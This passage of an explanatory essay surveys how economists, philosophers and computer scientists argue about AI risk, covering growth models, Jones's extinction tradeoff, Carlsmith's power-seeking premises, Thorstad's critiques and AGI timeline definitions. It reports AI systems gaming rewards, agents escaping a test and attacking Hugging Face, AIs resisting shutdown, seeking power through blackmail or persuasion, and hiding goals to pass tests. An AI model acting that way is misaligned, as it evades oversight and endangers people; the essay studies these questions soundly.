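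Besiroglu also offered a rough calculation based on a modern AI chip, which costs about $50,000 and performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its own capacity, the chip would earn back its price within a year, and productive capacity could double annually. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption about software, since people can know how fast a chip runs without knowing how to make it do a lawyer's job.

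Bottlenecks are the obvious objection to predictions of explosive growth. If AI did nine tenths of all work instantly but people still had to do the remaining tenth at their old speed, output would stop growing after a tenfold rise, even if everyone moved to the remaining work. A tenfold rise is still far more than Acemoglu estimates, so bottlenecks alone do not justify his estimate. The outcome depends on how much work AI cannot do and how quickly that share shrinks. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an advocate of the explosive view, debate whether AI that does most cognitive work would break with historical growth rates at all.

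In his Stanford talk, Besiroglu contrasted the two professions. In a survey, leading growth economists overwhelmingly expected about 2% growth a year over the coming century, and most were 90% confident that it would stay between 1% and 4%. By contrast, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 40% chance that by 2040 someone will have built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy output of an entire star. As Alma Mater reports, Besiroglu thinks economists remain sceptical for three reasons:

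- They extrapolate from the decades since the Second World War, when growth was remarkably steady, and set aside the earlier centuries in which it accelerated.
- They prefer simple models based on observable data, and consider forecasts about abilities that no AI has yet shown too unconstrained.
- They usually study what happens when an existing technology becomes cheaper and more common, rather than what happens when an entirely new ability appears.

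He is describing his opponents, and a growth economist might put it differently. Records from before 1800 are poor, and a forecaster who ignores abilities nobody has seen will avoid many false alarms. But the same forecaster will miss a real break until it has begun. The comparison is also uneven because it sets a survey of economists against a few bold individuals. A 2026 survey of both economists and AI experts is a better test of how far the professions differ.

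Besiroglu asked what would change economists' minds, and suggested breakthroughs in simulated office environments that made complex tasks much cheaper, and large, transparent experiments similar to field trials. He also mentioned growth that stayed below 2% despite major advances in AI, though that would seem to support the economists. Shenk is more hopeful about such tests in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). He finds that forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and traces the spread to three assumptions that he says people can already start to check.

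### Trading growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes both fast growth and extinction seriously and asks when the one is worth the risk of the other. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year the AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but also brings a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones looks for the T that maximises

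e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is utility, a measure of how good life is at a given level of consumption, with death set at zero.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in growth:

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calibrates v from the values economists place on preventing a death. If preventing the death of a 40-year-old American with 40 years to live is worth about $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ.

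If g is 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10. Since v is only 6, it makes sense to start. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones represents with γ.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much utility as the previous one. If consumption, c, is 1 today, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Then v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

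| Utility | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

The table assumes a 1% yearly risk. At 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start running the AI, whatever the curvature of utility. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", but they still show how heavily the advice depends on the assumed risk. Someone with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years at 1% but not at all at 2%.

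In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also considers a singularity, which he defines as an immediate jump to infinite consumption, and an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
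|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a cutoff of 7.1%, infinite wealth is not worth a one-in-ten chance of extinction. This is because, with γ = 2, infinite wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven. In the model, ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. With logarithmic utility or less curvature, infinite consumption justifies any gamble short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with more strongly curved utility.

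Longer lives change the answer because they don't lose value as people get richer. The effect becomes extreme when the model gives more weight to the distant future. For γ = 2, this extra weight lowers the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it to 91% if they double. Few people would accept a 91% risk of human extinction, and the result may reflect the method of adding up everyone's utility more than it reflects anything about AI. Jones concedes that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, while many people consider extinction much worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk.

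People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about what to do. Given a 10% growth rate and a one-off risk of 10%, someone with almost logarithmic utility would go ahead, while someone with γ = 2 would refuse. Income also matters. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5, and would start using an AI with a 2% yearly risk, which the average American should reject.

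Jones later turned from whether to use AI to how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If this risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces it. For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

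In most of the scenarios he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. In Stanford GSB (2026) he says he cannot give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This argument holds even if AI risk is only around 1%, but it assumes that safety spending works. Nobody can calibrate how well it works from past data, so a sceptic who accepts the 1% risk might still object that much of the money would be wasted.

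### What a formal model can settle

In 2023 Cowen challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to publish a formal model of how it would happen. There is a good case for this demand, because a weak step or a word used in two senses is easier to overlook in a verbal argument than in a formal model. Jones's paper, which appeared that November, only partly meets the demand. It formally models what to do about the risk, but Jones assumes the chance of extinction and does not model why an AI would kill anyone.

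Someone who fears AI could reply that a model of the catastrophe would need numbers nobody has measured, such as the chance that a system trained to be helpful has learned some other goal. Putting a guess into an equation doesn't make it better founded, and the lack of a model isn't evidence of safety. Economists often do without one, as Cowen did when he based his expectation for AI on the boom of the 1990s. His demand for a model is more reasonable as a request to state each step clearly than as a condition for taking the danger seriously.

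Two economists used their discipline's tools to study existential risk and reached opposite conclusions. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI systems as closely resembling the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Such an agent can cope only in what economists call a small world, where it knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Naudé concludes that AI systems are therefore too restricted to be much of a threat, and that existential risk from AI is "still science fiction". He still wants economists to study it, partly because he thinks philosophers have damaged the subject by giving too much weight to tiny chances of enormous losses.

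In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) calls the risk "imminent". He expects AI that transforms the economy to arrive within one to four decades, because of past progress and the strong economic incentives to build it. He thinks making such AI safe will be hard, and he doubts that more computing power will solve the problem. He then uses economics to ask whether reducing the risk is worth the cost, how much to discount the future, and how to quantify a danger that has never happened.

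Each paper depends on a claim about technology that economics cannot test. Naudé claims that AI systems stay within narrow, well-defined situations, and Growiec claims that their makers will struggle to control them. Naudé's claim has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, less than four years after he published it in November 2022. The attack does not prove Growiec right about extinction, because an agent can escape a test without being beyond human control.

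## How philosophers and computer scientists argue about AI risk

Economists mostly leave it to others to decide whether AI systems would ever try to take power from people. Philosophers and computer scientists have both studied the question. Philosophers want an argument whose conclusion follows from premises that survive criticism, while computer scientists would rather see a system misbehave, or a graph of the trend in its abilities.

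### Carlsmith's six premises

If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Critics therefore attack the premises one at a time. Philosophers also accept thought experiments as evidence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses one to test the idea that a very intelligent machine would come to see what is morally right and act on it. He imagines a program whose only goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not give it the goal of winning or helping the poor. The example shows that a machine can be very intelligent without having good goals, but not how often that would happen.

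*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-premise argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

Two years later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

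| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
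| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of almost all humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. On premise 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for their behaviour and do not directly control their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and training it hard against visible power-seeking might be enough. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that accidents often lead to corrections, as when nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

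He did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

The superforecasters give a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They become less worried than he is only when they consider what would happen once dangerous systems were in use. The largest difference is on premise 5, where Carlsmith's estimate is eight times theirs. The two sides would therefore gain little from arguing about when powerful AI will arrive, and should instead argue about whether people could contain a disaster that had already cost a trillion dollars.

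Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-term questions. He also considers premise 6 largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. But replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%. He admits he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they didn't.

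Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, also asked academics and AI researchers to review the report. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists their probabilities, which range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Another reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make their review public in that format.

Two of the reviewers reached 2% for nearly opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, partly because he suspects that people will have to understand such a system's goals before they can build it. But if dangerous ones came into use, he gave a 95% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. A software engineer on an AI research team put the arrival of APS systems at 90% and the disaster at 10%, expecting people to learn from earlier accidents. New evidence that powerful AI was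 close should therefore have raised Wallace's estimate of the risk a lot and the engineer's very little.

### Does multiplying the steps hide the danger?

Some reviewers complained that Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of several premises, biases the result downwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People rarely feel sure enough of a premise to give it 95%, so each additional premise lowers the product. Six premises at 95% each give a product of 74%, but six at 80% give only 26%.

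When people estimate a later premise, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. By the time AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the precautions people expect today must have failed, so a reader who estimates premise 5 with today's institutions in mind will be too optimistic. The conclusion could also be true even if some premises are false. A company might release a dangerous system that does not look attractive to use, which Carlsmith's third premise does not cover.

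Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, would reverse the argument by listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of survival. Catastrophe then looks likely, even though the same cautious 80% made it look unlikely in the original argument.

Carlsmith acknowledges these biases but replies that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and some outcomes require many steps. He also tried a version with three premises, which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, though he concedes that he was already used to thinking in six steps.

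The reviews contain some evidence of the bias. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians. Part of that gap may come from using medians, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the individual products. But a bias of this size cannot explain why the reviewers' estimates differed by a factor of several million.

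### Would AI systems want power?

The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance. He has since explained his main doubt at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that defenders of the idea often run together:

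- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for AI catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks people who make such arguments have mostly supported the weaker claims.

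In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support instrumental convergence with a mathematical proof. They define an agent's power as the reward it can expect from its best available plan, averaged over the goals it might have. They show that, for most possible goals, the best plan keeps options open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes, and being switched off comes first in two of them. With a hundred other outcomes, it would come first in one in every 101 rankings.

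Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same counting most agents should choose to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would notice that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, then we can't learn much about whether it would resist a real shutdown by counting options.

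He also doubts that an agent's ranking is a matter of chance. There are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but that does not make harm more likely, because upbringing shapes what people value. Training might shape an AI's values in the same way. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that an agent that wanted to keep its options open might have a reason not to disempower people, since disempowering them would leave it with fewer other agents to deal with.

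These objections weaken the proof more than they weaken Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith worries that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training, and that developers would not know which one a system had learned. He does not assume that AI systems get their goals at random. Thorstad's paper concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. This is a much weaker claim than that premise 3 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true.

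### The singularity hypothesis

Thorstad also criticizes what he regards as the other leading argument for existential risk from AI, which relies on the singularity hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that its main philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, rely on growth assumptions that they have not adequately supported.

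A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum gives three of the paper's reasons. First, such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence, and people should give it very little credence until they have some. Second, good ideas become harder to find, as spending on drug and agricultural research shows, and even a small decline in returns becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. Third, a single bottleneck could stop the process.

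An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas become harder to find, because better AI also does research faster. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling also makes the AI four times as fast at research, the next two take six months and three months. If each makes it only one and a half times as fast, the next two take 16 months and about 21 months. Only the first case leads to an explosion, although ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both.

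*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also says the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It adds that progress would fizzle out if AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of computing power. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against its philosophical critics with both philosophical and empirical arguments.

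The evidence on whether AI can improve itself is incomplete. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that no AI has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI companies were saying that AI had sped up their research, but researchers had no agreed way to measure how much of that work it had automated. The two papers are compatible because a company can use AI to speed up research that people still direct.

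Carlsmith's argument does not require explosive self-improvement, so it still holds even if Thorstad is right about the singularity. Slower progress would mainly give people more time to notice and correct failures, which would lower the estimate for premise 5.

### What computer scientists count as evidence

Computer scientists usually want a demonstrated behaviour, a measured trend or a concrete threat model (a step-by-step account of how harm would happen). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives several examples of measurement, including tests of how well AI does machine-learning research and the organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Such trends are directly relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, but they measure systems' abilities rather than their goals.

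In 2023, some leading AI experts signed a call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied by asking how AI would cause extinction. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They argue that AI cannot hunt and depends on people for electricity and chips. Before it could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

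This argument is useful because it makes clear what would count as a warning. But an AI could gain power over people without being able to replace them. Carlsmith suggests it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into working for it, and might behave well for years because open defiance was not yet worth the risk. Richards and colleagues recommend preparing people for manipulation much as companies train staff to spot phishing emails. Such training might help against today's scams, but it is hard to know whether it would work against a much more capable system.

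Demonstrations of misbehaviour are even more contentious. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, they trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they later put it in a place full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. People who worry about AI take such cases as evidence that a system can do well in training and still have learned the wrong goal.

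Thorstad accepts that this happens but denies that it scales up to catastrophe. He argues that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that systems trained on a wide range of situations should make fewer such mistakes, much as humans do. No known example comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires.

Thorstad supports this with a small experiment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to imagine being superintelligent and having this goal. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused because of the harm. He takes this as evidence that language models are much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal at all costs.

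His experiment has the same weakness he finds in the others. It shows how one system answered a question when it had no power to infect anyone, which may be a poor guide to how a far more capable system would act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the related point that an AI system may understand what people want and still not do it.

The month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents were built on advanced language models, so nobody can dismiss them as simple systems, and a worried researcher can point out that they still did something their makers plainly did not want. But breaking into a company is very different from trying to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still say that no example shows the kind of goal the argument needs. A sceptic might add that behaviour during a test is weak evidence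 of how agents behave in ordinary use.

Thorstad expects this kind of failure to become less common as systems become more capable. Researchers could check this by running the same tests on successive generations of models, which would be more informative than another isolated incident. A rising failure rate would count heavily against him, but a falling one would support him less strongly, because a system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

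### A computer scientist borrows the philosopher's form

Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, used to think superhuman AI was too far off to plan for. In a blog post he wrote after the release of GPT-4, he says that GPT-4 and ChatGPT cut his estimate of how far away it was from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He changed his mind for a computer scientist's reason, because he saw systems do things he had not expected so soon. Yet when he tried to work out how dangerous such AI would be, he broke the question into separate claims, much as Carlsmith had. Assuming no relevant change in regulation, he asked for the probability of each of these:

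- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true, and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

He combines them as follows:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

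The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If A, B and C each have a 50% chance and D has an 80% chance, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. Without C it would be 5%. An extra premise can only lower the result in Carlsmith's argument, whereas an extra route to disaster raises it in Bengio's. This answers only part of the objection to multiplying steps, because people can still be too cautious about A or fail to imagine that it has happened. The formula also treats B and C as independent once A is true. If carelessness that allowed one were likely to allow the other too, the middle term would be smaller than 0.75.

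Bengio says the questions require expertise from several fields and suggests collecting answers from different groups. A computer scientist can estimate A from trends in AI. For B, Bengio relies on the history of genocide and war, and on Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that someone jokingly told to destroy humanity. No laboratory test could show how many people would seriously give such an order.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also combines the two approaches. It matches the evidence on misaligned goals and power-seeking to claims based on Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which claims have evidence behind them.

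### What each standard catches and misses

A premise-by-premise argument makes it hard to hide an unsupported step, such as the one from finding power useful to seeking it at any cost. It also lets people reason about systems nobody has built yet. But laying out the premises doesn't establish how likely they are, so reviewers of a single argument could give estimates that differed by a factor of millions. The argument can also omit possibilities its author didn't imagine. Carlsmith himself suspects that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed.

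Experiments can expose mistakes that careful reasoning misses. A philosopher might have argued for years about how to reward a tomato-watering agent without thinking of the bucket. But experiments reveal little about dangers that appear only in more capable systems, and a system that hides its goals could pass every test.

To write a formal economic model, people have to specify how large an effect is and how others will respond to it. For instance, Carlsmith's fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, and an economist would ask how much companies would spend to prevent losses on that scale. But writing a model does not correct the guesses that go into it, such as the risk figures that Charles Jones made up.

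None of the three standards works well for Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which he and the superforecasters disagree most. Nobody can safely test whether humanity would lose control after a trillion-dollar disaster, and no past case is similar enough to calibrate a model. Researchers can still study smaller parts of the question, such as how long people take to notice and stop an attack by AI agents, and whether they take longer as the agents become more capable.

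## When researchers talk past each other

Suppose an economist expects AGI in 2050 and a computer scientist expects it in 2030. If the economist means software that can do any office job and the computer scientist means software that can pass a set of exams, both could be right, and they could settle the disagreement by explaining their terms. But they might also mean the same thing and still be 20 years apart, in which case only evidence could settle it.

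### How to spot a verbal dispute

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping it between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who argue about this agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

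Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what some expression means. A partly verbal dispute also contains a real disagreement about the subject. Since people are often bad at defining their own words, he offers a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to state something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute.
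3. If they can, argue about that instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

Researchers can check whether a dispute is only about a word by trying to state it without that word. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will find little left to argue about once they stop saying "planet", but those debating whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. If the new dispute also looks verbal, researchers can repeat the test on its key word.

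When people offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests giving each its own label. The economist's machine could be AGI₁ and the computer scientist's AGI₂, and both researchers could then give a date for each. The labels can also expose false agreement, where two people give the same date for different machines.

The test has exceptions. Some words, perhaps including "good", may express ideas so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without using those words. In law and contracts, the meaning of a word can itself matter. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI, because parts of their contract depended on whether it had.

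### What "AGI" means and when people expect it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

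The forecasting website Metaculus hosts two questions that sound easier. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system that can hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics test and learn an old video game. The harder question, about the first "general" AI system, requires one that can pass a tougher conversation test, do well in exams in many subjects, write working computer programs and assemble a model Ferrari.

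A third definition comes from Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by two groups who disagree about how much AI will change the world. They define "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Three of the signatories, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, give their own median dates.

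| Who is forecasting | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes four tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | "General" AI that passes harder tests, including the model car | November 2030 |
| *AI 2027* authors, November 2025 | AI that matches top humans at virtually everything | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI that beats most professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |

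The conditional wording in the last row makes the gap look smaller than it is. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different answers. The harder Metaculus question does not assume that AGI will arrive this century, and its median is about 27 years earlier than that.

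Different definitions could, in principle, explain all of that. A person could expect a system to pass the Metaculus tests by 2030 and still think AI will take decades to outperform professionals in every desk job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could meet the Metaculus definition without being able to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. Unlike the panel's definition, however, the Metaculus definition requires robotics, so it is stricter in that respect.

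But several comparisons suggest that much of the gap is real. The two Metaculus dates are only about three years apart, although the second question is much harder. *AI 2027* uses a definition at least as demanding as the panel's and still puts AGI 15 to 20 years before the panel's median. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters who used the Metaculus definition in 2022 gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048. Because the definition was the same, it explains none of the difference, though timing explains some, since they made those forecasts before ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

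Nobody in these comparisons gave a date for both the Metaculus tests and the panel's definition, though the joint statement comes closest. All its signatories think AI could outscore the best humans on most current benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will do virtually all human work within a few years of that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The disagreement over how much the choice of definition matters is therefore about AI rather than about words.

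Small changes in wording can also matter, as they do in surveys about extinction. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. One remedy is to compare only people who mean roughly the same thing, as FutureSearch does in a tracker of forecasts about the automation of most cognitive work.

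Another approach is to avoid the term "AGI" and ask about something measurable. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Forecasts like these can be checked quickly. Experts expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

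### An economist against an AI theorist

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks debating whether AI progress would be sudden on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build a self-improving AI that would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson, the economist, thought intelligence depends on many separate pieces of knowledge. Firms develop these gradually and copy or buy them from one another, so no single project would get so far ahead.

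Both men expected enormous change. Hanson had looked at how growth sped up with farming and again with industry, and thought the world economy might double every few weeks in the next era. If they had banned the word "takeoff", they would still have disagreed about whether one project would capture the gains or the gains would spread through the economy. The answer affects the risk, because other AI systems and institutions could more easily resist a rogue AI that was not far ahead of them.

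Hanson and Yudkowsky also had different standards of argument. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had already tested on past innovation. Yudkowsky replied that all past innovation came from minds that could not redesign themselves, so it was a poor guide to what would happen once a mind could. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, since a fairly simple system had succeeded without using centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson answered that success at one board game is weak evidence about general intelligence.

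Neither has accepted the other's view. Hanson was still arguing in 2023 that a sudden takeoff by one system was unlikely, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Each can cite developments since 2008 in his favor. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, as Hanson's view suggests, but they used general learning methods, not the hand-built stores of knowledge that he had praised in the debate. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to automate AI research, so the central question is still open.

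### A debate with a vote

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The organisers give victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

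The vote is weak evidence of anyone's estimate of the risk, because the motion did not specify a probability or a date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could support the motion because they consider that risk far too high, or oppose it because they consider extinction unlikely. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The audience could have learned more if the organisers had asked for a probability before and after the debate.

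### Common ground between two camps

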